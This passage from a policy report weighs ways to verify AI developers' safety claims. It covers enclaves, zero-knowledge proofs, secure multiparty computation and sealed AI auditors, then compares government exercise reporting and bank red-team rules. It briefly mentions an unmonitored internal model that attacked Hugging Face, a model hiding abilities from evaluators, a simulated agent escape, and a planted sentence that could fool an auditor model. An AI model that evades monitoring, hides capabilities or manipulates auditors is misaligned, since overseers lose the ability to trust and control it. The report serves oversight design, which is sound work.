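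Google didn't manage to do this in the actual test because rewriting its software would have taken too much engineering. AVERI went ahead knowing that it couldn't inspect all the code. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders couldn't rebuild every part of the system software to check it. Because Google was the developer, the host and part of the verification process, AVERI still had to trust it a good deal. The paper reports these gaps openly, although most of its authors work at Google or at OpenMined, which supplied the software.

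The paper gives no safety scores for the model and no measured overhead. Its overhead figure of less than 5% comes from NVIDIA, which makes the GPU. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now human work, such as legal agreements and code review. Model size is another obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single GPU, but the largest models would need many enclaves working together.

All enclaves depend on the hardware. If the manufacturer's keys leak, or the manufacturer colludes with the host, an attestation can't be trusted. Schnabl and colleagues also cite several attacks on enclaves, including some that infer secrets from side effects of a computation and some that interfere with memory. Running the same test on two manufacturers' chips would make a result harder to fake, but secrets could then leak from either chip.

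Scores alone may not be enough for an evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding an ability. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes letting such evaluators analyse the model's internal computations inside an enclave, through a standard interface that doesn't reveal the weights. A second system would limit what information leaves, so that nobody could reconstruct the model bit by bit. The paper describes the underlying hardware as ready for use, but someone still has to build and test the interface, so its cost is unknown.

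Protected hardware could eventually help show progress too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that such hardware could prove that a developer ran particular automated tests at regular intervals during training. Outsiders would then have a series of results instead of the one the developer chose to publish.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check a calculation without seeing the model's weights. The developer runs the model on its own computers, which don't need a trusted chip, and produces the proof as a file.

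It may seem impossible to check a calculation without repeating it, but random tests can do it. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C. Instead of multiplying A by B, a checker can pick a random column of numbers r and test whether

A × (B × r) = C × r.

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about a trillion steps and the test about 300 million. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. For a typical 31-bit prime, that is less than one in two billion.

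Proof systems extend this idea to every step of the model. The developer first commits to all the numbers in the calculation, so it can't change them after learning the random tests. It also adds random masks so that passing the tests reveals nothing about the weights. The checker sees the questions, the answers and the hash of the model. With some extra work, the developer can hide the answers too and prove only the final score.

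The developer needs the questions to produce the proof, so this method, unlike an enclave, can't hide an evaluator's test from the developer. If a second model grades the answers, the developer must also prove that model's calculations. No proof can cover a human grader's judgement.

South and colleagues were the first to demonstrate such proofs for evaluations of many kinds of model, but the models were tiny. A proof took 3.1 seconds for an image classifier with 19,800 parameters and 142 seconds for an image generator with about a million. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, it took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes), and the developer needed a 219-gigabyte file to produce it. Checking the proof took less than three seconds. Each token needs a new proof, so a 100-token answer would have taken more than three days on one machine.

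Proofs have become much faster since then. The best recent account is Solberg's *Sable* (2026), which describes his own system and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives the figures for the earlier system zkLLM.

| System | Model size, parameters | Reported proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one token | Yes |
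| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

The systems ran on different hardware and proved slightly different things, so the table shows only the general trend. Proving time also depends heavily on the setup. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured a proving time of about 104 seconds for just 16 tokens with the smallest version of GPT-2 on 32 processor threads.

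*Beyond Training* (September 2026) still rated such proofs as needing research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them as a product. That rating is fair if a company would have to prove every answer it gives to customers, because a proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the same text.

A safety test is a much smaller job. Solberg puts the cost of a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so proving 200 such attempts would cost about $13 and take one GPU around five hours. Proving 10,000 would cost $640. Proofs for the largest commercial models would be more expensive, but cost no longer seems a good reason to rule out proofs for evaluations.

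Sable and FlashProve both have limitations that justify caution. Sable does not hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so he recommends Sable for open models. FlashProve hides the weights, but Anthropic demonstrated it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights are public. By default, each FlashProve proof covers only one token of the model's output. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a normal system needs to process the same prompt.

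The most serious problem is that both systems prove the behaviour of a converted copy of the model rather than the original. Commercial models use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding varies slightly with the hardware and the order of operations. Proofs need exact whole numbers, so Solberg and Anthropic each converted the model to whole-number arithmetic first. Solberg's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. One different token near the start of an answer could turn a refusal into compliance. A proof that the converted model failed 4 of 200 times therefore does little to establish whether the original would have failed 4 times or 10. The developer could solve this by selling the converted model, which Solberg shows is practical, but customers would get a slightly less accurate product.

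Song, an independent researcher, tries to avoid using a substitute calculation by checking random samples of the original and allowing for rounding. This works when a company secretly replaces its model with a cheaper one, because nearly every sample will be wrong. It is much less suitable for safety tests because, at the default settings, a company could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass the check. Stricter settings require more samples and cost more.

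*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs even less computation, in which the developer commits to a record of the whole calculation and reveals random parts of it. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof of a model with 7 billion parameters. But the revealed parts include some of the weights, and a random check can easily miss a small change.

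### Adding up secret numbers

Secure multiparty computation is useful when several companies want a joint figure but none wants to reveal its own. Suppose three developers each test their models with 200 attacks and count 4, 8 and 24 failures. Each developer splits its count into three random-looking numbers, called shares, that add up to the count, ignoring the thousands. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two.

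| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum, ignoring thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 371 | 842 | 791 | 4 |
| B's count | 655 | 190 | 163 | 8 |
| C's count | 28 | 517 | 479 | 24 |
| Total of each column | 54 | 549 | 433 | 36 |

Each developer adds up the shares it holds and announces only that total. The three totals, 54, 549 and 433, add up to 1,036. Dropping the thousands digit leaves 36 failures in 600 attempts, or 6%. Developer B has seen 842 and 517 from its competitors, but it learns nothing from these shares because each was equally likely whatever the competitor's count was.

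Participants can still subtract their own counts from the total, as with any total for a small group. If A and B cooperate, they can work out C's count exactly.

Adding numbers like this takes almost no time. More complicated calculations require the parties to exchange messages at many steps, and running a whole language model this way is very slow. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the overhead to this communication. For AI safety, the method is therefore best suited to combining counts of failures, incidents or near misses.

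The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the mayor's office and local employers, used secure multiparty computation to measure the pay gap between women and men without seeing any employer's payroll. Researchers at Boston University built a web page that added a random number to each figure an employer entered. The university received the disguised figures, and the council received the random numbers in encrypted form. Neither could read an employer's data alone, but together they could compute the totals.

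In 2016, 69 employers contributed data on about 112,600 employees, and women earned 77 cents for every dollar that men earned. The next year, 114 employers with about 167,000 employees took part, and the figure was 76 cents. The cryptography protected the employers' figures, but the group had changed so much between the two years that the drop doesn't show that the gap widened.

The other example is closer to AI safety. In 2020, researchers at MIT reported on SCRAM, a platform for measuring losses from cyberattacks, which companies are usually reluctant to disclose even to each other. Six large companies encrypted their data so that a server could do calculations without decrypting it, and the companies had to cooperate to unlock the results. The first calculation measured how widely the six had adopted 171 security measures. The second linked the financial losses from 49 incidents to the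 measures that had failed.

SCRAM shows that a group about as small as that of the leading AI developers can share embarrassing information this way. However, the 49 incidents were spread over 171 measures, with few cases for each, so the results were more useful for deciding what to fix than for estimating a trend.

When the inputs are hidden from everyone, nobody can question a suspiciously low figure, as a human intermediary could. If developer C enters 2 failures when it had 24, the total will be 14 and nothing will look wrong. Even an honest mistake, such as entering monthly salaries where the form asks for yearly ones, can be hard to find. To help catch wrong entries, each developer could commit to the count it entered by publishing a hash of it, and an outside evaluator already working at that company could check the count against its records.

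### A sealed AI auditor

All these methods require someone to write down the calculation exactly. Many important questions, such as whether a developer's staff took warnings about a model seriously, are too vague for that. In 2025, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues argued that a capable AI model in a protected environment could take the place of a trusted human intermediary in such cases. The model would read the private records, release only an answer that both sides had agreed to release, and keep nothing.

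Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a developer ran its jailbreak test more than once and published the best result. They both sign a plan that specifies which records the model will read, the exact instructions it will get, and the form of the answer, which might be a single "yes" or "no". The developer then encrypts its logs and messages so that only the enclave can read them. The chip attests that the agreed model received the agreed instructions, and the evaluator receives the one-word answer. Ordinary software can enforce the limit on the answer, so even a model that misbehaves can't reveal more than one bit of information per run.

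An open-source prototype already runs such plans in a real enclave, though it isn't ready for routine use. The enclave should add only a modest cost, since a model does the same work reading the records there as it would anywhere else. It is harder to determine whether anyone should believe the answer.

The sealed auditor is a model that might be wrong, and nobody can read the transcripts to check. METR's AI agents made mistakes when they analysed the Hugging Face attack, but the researchers could read those transcripts themselves. Even a small error rate is a problem if the auditor is asked whether any transcript shows deception. If it wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless transcripts and reads 10,000 of them, it will almost certainly answer "yes", even for an honest developer. It would be better to ask whether the number of flagged transcripts exceeds a threshold that the two sides had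 set by testing the auditor on known examples.

A developer that believes a "yes" is wrong could appeal by submitting more evidence to the enclave. It might abuse appeals by submitting slightly different evidence until the answer changed, so the system should publish a record of every failed appeal. A false "no" is harder to correct because the developer has no reason to appeal it and the evaluator cannot tell that it is false.

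Deliberate deception is another danger. If the auditor is an open model, both sides can inspect it, but the developer can also experiment on its own copy until it finds a sentence that, hidden in the logs, makes the model answer "no". A secret model would be harder to fool this way, but the developer would have to trust that its answers didn't leak information. For example, it could answer "yes" whenever it detected a certain training technique. One possible solution is to use several models from different organisations and release only the majority answer.

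The developer also chooses which records the sealed model receives, and it could leave out the logs of bad runs. The model is therefore probably most practical as a supplement to human evaluators. An evaluator with broad access to the company would work out which questions matter and where the evidence is. The model would then answer those questions every week, and the evaluator would return from time to time to check that it was still receiving complete records. Weekly answers to the same question could also show whether a problem was becoming rarer, which a single visit can't do.

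### What a correct computation leaves open

Suppose the developer in the original example commits to its test, runs it in an enclave and publishes a signed result of 4 successes in 200 attempts. Readers can be confident that this test gave this result on this model, but they don't know whether the developer had already trained the model to refuse those 200 attacks, or whether the attacks were any good. South and colleagues acknowledge that a signed evaluation is only as useful as the evaluation itself. An outside evaluator can fix this by supplying its own secret test, as AVERI did, but then readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement about what to test.

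Technical methods can also partly verify that customers get the audited model. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the model that serves customers also runs in an enclave, and each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model. South and colleagues would let a customer challenge the developer to prove that the committed model could have produced a particular answer. But these links cover the model's weights, and many safeguards are separate from the weights. A developer could switch off its filters or stop monitoring accounts without changing the model's hash, and these checks wouldn't detect it unless the signed statement also covered those systems.

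None of these methods can show that a developer has no other models. Even a flawless proof about one of OpenAI's released models would not have revealed the unmonitored internal model that attacked Hugging Face.

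## How governments report the results of emergency exercises

No technical method can make an organisation look for its own weaknesses and record them honestly. Whether it does so depends a lot on who will read the record. Governments have faced this problem for decades with preparedness exercises for pandemics, floods or cyberattacks. A frank report on an exercise can embarrass ministers, alarm the public or help an attacker, but if officials keep it secret, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has fixed the weaknesses. The Covid-19 pandemic gave researchers a rare chance to compare countries' preparedness scores with what happened in a real emergency.

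### From the exercise to a retest

Many American exercises follow a common method called HSEEP, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets out in *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020).

Suppose a county rehearses its response to a flood and aims to open shelters for 5,000 people within 12 hours. It opens shelters for only 3,000 because nobody has a current list of who holds the keys to the schools. Evaluators record this in an after-action report, which describes what the exercise showed and what needs correcting. They also rate the county's performance of the task on a four-step scale from "without challenges" to "unable to be performed".

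The participants then agree on corrective actions. FEMA's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020) is a template that combines the report with an improvement plan, a table that lists the responsible organisation and completion date for each action. It also has a space for a protective marking, so the exercise's sponsor can restrict who reads the report. According to FEMA, the corrective actions should improve plans and build capabilities, which a later exercise can test.

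That later test is essential because completing an action may not fix the problem. The county could update its list of keyholders, mark the action as complete, and find at the next flood that half the phone numbers no longer work. It would need a second exercise to learn whether the shelters open any faster, because a tracker of completed actions would show progress either way.

### American self-assessments

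FEMA also combines results from across the country. According to a February 2026 Federal Register notice, states, territories, urban areas and tribes that receive federal preparedness grants must set targets for their emergency capabilities. They then estimate their current capabilities and the remaining gaps. These are self-assessments, and readers outside government may not see the details. CTCOG's *2025 SPR* (2025), a regional assessment from central Texas, is marked "For Official Use Only", although the regional council has put it online.

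FEMA uses these assessments in its annual National Preparedness Report. The 13th edition, published in January 2025, also draws on a survey of households (FEMA, 2025). However, the coverage is incomplete. For the *2023 National Preparedness Report* (2023), FEMA did not collect information on preparedness from the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations, whose failures can cause an emergency or make one much worse.

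On average, communities had achieved 59% of their targets for sheltering and feeding people in 2023. *FEMA Notes Decline In Disaster Preparedness*, an article in the gun owners' magazine American Rifleman, cites this figure as a sign of poor preparedness. But communities set their own targets. If a county can shelter 3,000 people and has a target of 5,000, it achieves 60%. If it raises the target to 6,000 because of a new flood map, its score falls to 50%, even though it has the same number of beds. A less conscientious county could lower its target to 4,000 and score 75%. FEMA could avoid this ambiguity by publishing the change in the number of people that communities can shelter alongside the percentage.

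The report also gives some results by region. Because each region contains many communities, this helps readers locate a problem without identifying a particular county. For example, communities in the region that covers Alaska, Idaho, Oregon and Washington reported that their capability to shelter and relocate people fell by about 30% during 2023.

### Exercise Cygnus

The British government kept the frank report on its best-known emergency exercise, Exercise Cygnus, to itself. The exercise simulated a severe flu pandemic over three days in October 2016 and involved more than 950 people, according to the UK Government's *Annex A* (2020).

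Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) found "silo planning" between and within some organisations, and a poor understanding of the effects that a pandemic affecting half the population could have. The national plan was spread across a 2011 strategy and at least eight other documents. The report was marked "OFFICIAL - SENSITIVE" and was not published at the time.

After Covid-19 arrived, doctors, journalists and members of parliament asked for the Cygnus report. Four government bodies had declined every request and someone was threatening to sue, according to an internal submission to ministers that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released. The Guardian published a leaked copy in May 2020. The health secretary, Matt Hancock (2020), officially published the report on 20 October, four years to the day after the exercise ended. Two campaigners replied that it was the same document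 the Guardian had published and did not contain the full findings (Leigh Day's *Response To Announcement Of Publication Of Cygnus Report*, 2020).

The government said in a written answer, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, that it did not routinely publish exercise reports and had worried that publication could harm the response to Covid-19. That concern might justify some delay in 2020, but it can't explain the delay in the three years before the pandemic. The security argument was also weak for most of these findings, because a virus can't exploit a published report about poor coordination.

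The more serious failure was that much of the corrective work remained unfinished. The report identified 22 detailed lessons, and by June 2020 the government considered that it had fully dealt with eight. A progress table released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) shows, for example, that NHS England had updated its own operating framework in 2017, but the plan for how all the organisations would work together was still to be "taken forward". Some pandemic work had stopped because officials were preparing for a possible no-deal exit from the EU.

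Publishing the Exercise Cygnus report in 2017 would have let members of parliament ask about each lesson every year, though they might not have done so. It also would not have guaranteed that the UK was prepared for Covid-19. In November 2026, the Inquiry concluded that the UK had been "woefully ill-prepared" to run an effective national system of testing, tracing and isolation (LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government 'effectively blind' during pandemic, inquiry finds*). Cygnus had simulated flu at the height of a pandemic, when such a system would have been of little use, so even implementing all 22 lessons would probably not have produced one.

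### Exercise Pegasus

The Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, proposed much stricter rules. It recommended that governments in the UK publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, unless national security prevents it, and, within six months, an action plan setting out who will do what. It also recommended that they hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, according to the text reproduced by the Scottish Government (2026).

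Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, was the first test of this approach. It was a "Tier 1" exercise, meaning a national one that involves ministers and the government's crisis committee (NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*). Every government department and the devolved governments were due to take part. The main exercise days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a pandemic (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In November 2025 a minister promised that the government would publish the findings as part of its "commitment to transparency" (UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness*, 2025).

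The Inquiry's deadline for a report would have been the end of January 2026 if counted from the third phase. The government instead planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026 and a report the following winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That report did not appear to have been published by early December. The government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which finally replaced the 2011 strategy that Cygnus had tested, uses some early findings from Pegasus. Acting on findings before publishing them is sensible, but until the report is published, outsiders can't check whether the strategy deals with the exercise's worst failures.

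The UK government publishes its progress on each of the Inquiry's recommendations. Its June 2025 update lists the recommendation for regular reports on national preparedness as closed (UK Government, 2025). The public learned far less about the Cygnus lessons before 2020, but the government decides for itself when to close a recommendation.

Pegasus is also an imperfect retest of Cygnus because it took place nine years later, after a real pandemic, and focused on earlier stages of an outbreak. If coordination was better in 2025, the two reports couldn't show how much of the improvement was due to the lessons of 2016.

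### European assessments

The EU follows up more formally on weaknesses in health preparedness. Under Regulation 2022/2371, member states report on their preparedness every three years, and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, an EU agency, assesses their plans on the same cycle. A country that receives recommendations has nine months to present an action plan with milestones. It can reject a recommendation but must give its reasons. The European Commission then reports on overall progress to the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

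The requirement that officials explain why they refuse a recommendation is especially useful. Without it, they could quietly drop an expensive recommendation, and later readers would not know whether they had disagreed with it or forgotten it.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has run the Cyber Europe cyberattack exercises since 2010, usually every two years. The argument for secrecy is stronger here than it was for Cygnus, because a hacker can exploit a published weakness. ENISA therefore publishes general findings and keeps sensitive details among the participants. Its report on the 2014 exercise was a "public version" that the member states had approved. Readers can use the public reports to learn about common problems but not to measure progress, because the scenario changed from aviation in 2018 to healthcare in 2022 and energy in 2024.

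### The World Health Organization's two scores

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses a system that lets people compare governments' self-assessments with outsiders' conclusions. All 196 countries bound by the International Health Regulations must assess themselves every year. They can also volunteer for a Joint External Evaluation (JEE), normally every four to five years (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*).

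In the yearly self-assessment known as SPAR, governments rate themselves from 1 to 5 on 15 capacities, such as surveillance and laboratories. According to *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities*, level 1 means limited or no capacity and level 5 means advanced or sustained capacity.

*Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* describes how this works in Sierra Leone. Officials from several sectors meet for two or three days at the end of each year, with support from the WHO and other partners. They discuss the evidence for each score in small groups before the whole meeting tries to reach a consensus. This is more demanding than having one official fill in a form, but most of the participants have a stake in the result.

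In an external evaluation, foreign experts visit the country, review the government's self-assessment and agree on scores with its officials. The WHO publishes the report. Because the host government helps set the scores, the evaluation is less independent than its name suggests.

The main systems differ in who writes the result and what becomes public:

| System | Who writes the result | Who sees it in full | What the public gets | Pooled? | Who follows up |
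|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exercises under HSEEP | The exercise's sponsor | Whoever the sponsor allows | Whatever the sponsor releases | No | The organisations named in the plan |
| US self-assessments | States, tribes, territories and urban areas | FEMA | A yearly national report | Yes | Mainly the communities themselves |
| UK, Cygnus | Public Health England | Government and participants | The report, after four years | No | Government officials |
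| UK, Pegasus | The health department and its agencies | Government, so far | A report due in winter 2026 | No | The government, with public updates on the Inquiry's recommendations |
| EU health assessments | ECDC | The country and the Commission | A progress report every three years | Partly | The country, through an action plan |
| Cyber Europe | ENISA | Participants | General findings after each exercise | Yes | ENISA and member states |
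| WHO self-assessment | The country's government | Everyone can see the scores | Scores every year | Also as averages | The government |
| WHO external evaluation | Foreign experts and the government | Everyone | A full report, every four to five years at best | No | The government, through a national plan |

### How far governments overrate themselves

Comparing the two WHO scores gives a rare measurement of how generously institutions grade themselves. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compares 108 external evaluations with the self-assessments that the same countries completed in the same year. It covers 93 countries between 2016 and 2023, with 1,445 pairs of scores on matching indicators, and converts the five levels to a scale with 20 points per level.

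On average, governments scored themselves 13.2 points higher than external evaluations did (95% interval 10.3 to 16.0), or about two-thirds of a level. The gap was 11 points in high-income countries, nearly the same as in low-income ones. Self-scores are still informative, because countries that rate themselves highly also tend to get higher external scores. An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations (IHR) core capacities and health coverage found correlations of 0.51 to 0.79 between self-scores and external scores for matching indicators.

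The gap narrowed from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 8 in 2018–2020 and 6 from mid-2022 to 2023. In the last period, 25 of 28 indicators showed no statistically significant difference. Bishowkarma and colleagues attribute the narrowing to improvements in the two questionnaires, which now define capacities more similarly. This explanation is plausible and suggests that part of the original gap came from differences in the questions rather than from flattery.

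The improvement is uncertain for several reasons. The latest period includes only 22 evaluations, compared with 52 in the first, so real differences are harder to detect. Most of the countries evaluated also differed between periods, which creates the same composition effect that can distort an average across AI developers. A government that scores itself in December may also already know what foreign experts concluded in June. The two scores would then agree in years with an external evaluation, while self-scores in other years could be as generous as before. All the researchers work for the WHO, which runs both systems, but they published the unflattering results along with the better ones.

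A developer's self-assessment could easily have a similar bias, but subtracting 13 points from its safety score would not reliably correct for it, because the WHO gap ranged from 8 points in Europe to 23 in South-East Asia and changed by a factor of three in a few years. An outside evaluator would have to measure the gap for each developer by repeating some of its tests.

### Whether the scores predicted Covid-19 outcomes

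Even an honest score may not predict how well a country will cope with an emergency. Researchers have studied the WHO's external evaluations and also the Global Health Security Index, a ranking by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The index's 2019 edition ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second.

An early study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020), compared countries' scores with how quickly they found their first COVID-19 case and how many people had died by 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths per million, with a correlation of 0.31 for the Index and 0.37 for the external evaluations. Neither score significantly predicted deaths after adjustment for other factors, and the share of people aged 65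 and over was a much better predictor.

A larger study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), covered 177 countries up to September 2021. It used estimates of infections and deaths that corrected for missing data, and it adjusted for age, income, altitude and other conditions. None of 12 preparedness measures had a meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Higher trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections.

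Defenders of the scores object that better-prepared countries count more of their cases. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that official figures included 28.2% of infections in high-income countries and 0.45% in sub-Saharan Africa. At those rates, a high-income country would report about 63 times as many infections per person as a sub-Saharan African country with the same true infection rate. Counts of AI incidents can mislead in the same way.

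After correcting for this, Ledesma and colleagues found that a 10% higher score on the Index was associated with 13.5% fewer infections in the first 100 days and 9.1% fewer in the first 300. Deaths were 15.7% and 10.3% lower, though the 10.3% difference could be due to chance.

Undercounting can't fully explain why this result differs from that of Bollyky and colleagues, since both teams used corrected estimates from the same institute. The studies cover different periods and adjust for different factors. Ledesma and colleagues relied mainly on the 2021 edition of the Index, which came out nearly two years into the pandemic, although they checked their result using the 2019 edition. One member of their team works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

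The most recent study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that wealth explains much of the disagreement. It examined how far deaths exceeded the normal level in 59 countries. Countries with higher preparedness scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when the researchers analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, the association was no longer statistically significant in most years. Splitting the countries into two groups makes any association harder to detect, so this doesn't prove that preparedness is useless. Still, a high score may largely indicate that a country is rich and well governed, much as some AI safety benchmarks mostly measure a model's general ability.

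Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, think critics expect too much of preparedness scores. The scores are meant to find gaps, such as a missing laboratory, and filling a gap can be necessary without being sufficient. For example, a country with good laboratories may have leaders who ignore them. This is a fair defence of using the scores to decide what to fix, but it does not support a government or developer that presents a higher score as proof that a disaster would now do less harm.

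### Exercises about AI

Governments have held few public AI exercises, and their reports reveal little about how well participants performed. In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two discussion exercises on AI security incidents with companies and other agencies. The main public result was a playbook, released in January 2025, on how to share information about such incidents. The playbook is useful to responders, but it doesn't show how well the participants did or whether they would do better next time.

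In 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, hosted a simulated Taiwan crisis for members and staff of two US House committees. The scenario included AI-assisted cyberattacks on American ports, railways and airports. Participants had to decide which networks to defend first and how to work with private operators, according to SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*.

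The most detailed public record also comes from a think tank. RAND's *Infinite Potential* is an after-action report on seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who included former federal officials, acted as policymakers in a scenario in which China exploited Americans' anger about AI and job losses, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. They struggled to work out who was responsible in time to act. RAND recommends that the government gain a better view of advanced AI development and prepare playbooks for incidents. The findings reflect the views of players and researchers and do not measure the government's readiness, and RAND cannot require anyone to carry out its recommendations.

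Developers hold exercises too. OpenAI told Axios that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" (Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*). Outsiders would learn more if OpenAI published a few results, such as how long staff took to notice a simulated escape by an AI agent and how long they took to shut the agent down.

### What AI developers could copy

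Developers could start by writing a frank report for people who need the details and a public one that lists the same findings by number. Because the Cygnus lessons were numbered, people could later say that the government had dealt with eight of the 22. A developer could withhold the description of a dangerous weakness in its safeguards but leave its number in the public list, so that readers would know how many weaknesses remained open.

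Each entry should also name a corrective action, the team responsible and a deadline. An attacker could learn from an entry such as "Extend monitoring to every internal model by 1 March" that some models are not yet monitored, so a developer might reasonably delay publishing that entry until it has closed the gap. Most entries would need less caution. If the developer decides against a recommended fix, it could give its reasons, as EU countries must.

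An outside evaluator should then retest the weakness before the developer marks it as fixed. Until then, the public list should describe it as "reported fixed, not yet retested". That label would have suited the monitoring flaws that OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research it had patched. Retesting is easier for developers than for governments, because a national pandemic exercise takes thousands of people and months of planning, while an evaluator can rerun many automated tests in days.

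Full publication, as in the WHO's external evaluations, would be harder for AI developers to adopt. A government with a poor score may be embarrassed, but its citizens can't easily switch to another country's health service. A developer could lose customers to a rival, which could also learn from a detailed report. Developers therefore have stronger reasons to refuse a voluntary evaluation or demand redactions, so a legal duty to take part matters more for them.

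The timetable would also have to change, and retests should follow major releases and changes to safeguards instead of a fixed schedule. A three-year cycle may suit pandemic planning, because hospitals, laboratories and chains of command change slowly. But a developer that waited three years to retest a weakness would be testing a model with little connection to the original.

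## How financial supervisors handle confidential red-team results

Large banks have more in common with AI developers than health ministries do. They compete for customers, and a published account of how someone broke into their systems would help the next attacker. Even so, the EU's most important banks must let experts attack their live systems at least every three years and report the results to an authority. The public doesn't see the results, but authorities in other EU countries can rely on the test without repeating it.

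The duty comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), usually called the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Banks can find practical guidance in the European Central Bank (ECB)'s *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), where TIBER stands for threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming.

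The rules also apply to clearing houses and to the largest payment companies, exchanges and insurers, though an authority can exempt a firm whose risks don't justify a test. The ECB is also the testing authority for the banks it supervises directly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025).

### A test from start to finish

| Stage | Who does the work | Time |
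|---|---|---|
| Scope | The bank proposes it and the authority approves it | Within 6 months of the authority's notice |
| Threat intelligence | An outside company | About 4 weeks |
| Attack | Testers, usually from outside | At least 12 weeks |
| Reports and replay | The testers and the bank's defenders | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack |
| Summary and repair plan | The bank | Within 8 weeks of the authority accepting those reports |

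A bank that used all the time allowed but ran the shortest permitted attack would need about 60 weeks, plus time to plan the attack and time for the authority to read the reports.

The bank starts by listing every function whose failure would seriously harm it, such as payments. It can leave some of them out of the test, but it must give a reason for each omission, and its board and then the authority must approve the document. This is a good answer to the problem of narrow scope in OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators. A bank can still propose to leave out a system it knows to be weak, but an official will see the omission and can refuse it.

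The bank then hires a company to find out who might attack it and how. Investigators look for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, and revealing posts by employees. They propose attack scenarios, and the bank chooses at least three. One can involve an imagined future threat, but the others must be based on evidence about real attackers.

The testers try to reach "flags", which are agreed targets such as control of a payment system. Only a small control team at the bank knows about the test, because the staff who defend the systems would be more alert than usual if they knew. AI developers could test their monitoring the same way. A red team that plays a misbehaving AI agent would learn more about how staff respond to alerts if the staff thought the agent was real.

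If the testers get stuck, the control team can help them, for example by giving them access to an internal network. This stops one strong outer defence from hiding weak inner ones. But a count of captured flags is misleading without a record of this help, which the testers' report must include.

The bank chooses and pays the testers, so they have a potential conflict of interest. To limit it, the rules require a team leader with at least five years' experience, at least two other members with two years each, and references from five earlier jobs. The authority can also stop the bank from hiring testers who don't qualify, and it assigns its own test managers, who approve the attack plan and hear from the testers every week. The ECB bars significant banks from using their own staff as testers. Other firms may do so with approval, but need outside testers for every third test.

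After the attack, the testers and defenders write separate reports and review the events together. The authority receives a summary of which flags the testers captured, what the defenders noticed, how serious each weakness is and what caused it. The repair plan lists the staff responsible for each fix, the expected completion date and the risk of doing nothing.

The authority can ask for versions without sensitive details, such as the names of machines. Officials follow the whole test but don't have to keep a copy of everything they learn. This is wise because an archive of every bank's weaknesses would attract hackers. An AI regulator could similarly inspect a working jailbreak on the developer's premises and keep only a description.

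The system is weaker at checking repairs. The regulation doesn't require the testers to return and check them, and the ECB says only that the bank's supervisor "might" follow up on the results. A bank's repairs could therefore go untested for three years, until the next full test.

### What the attestation certifies

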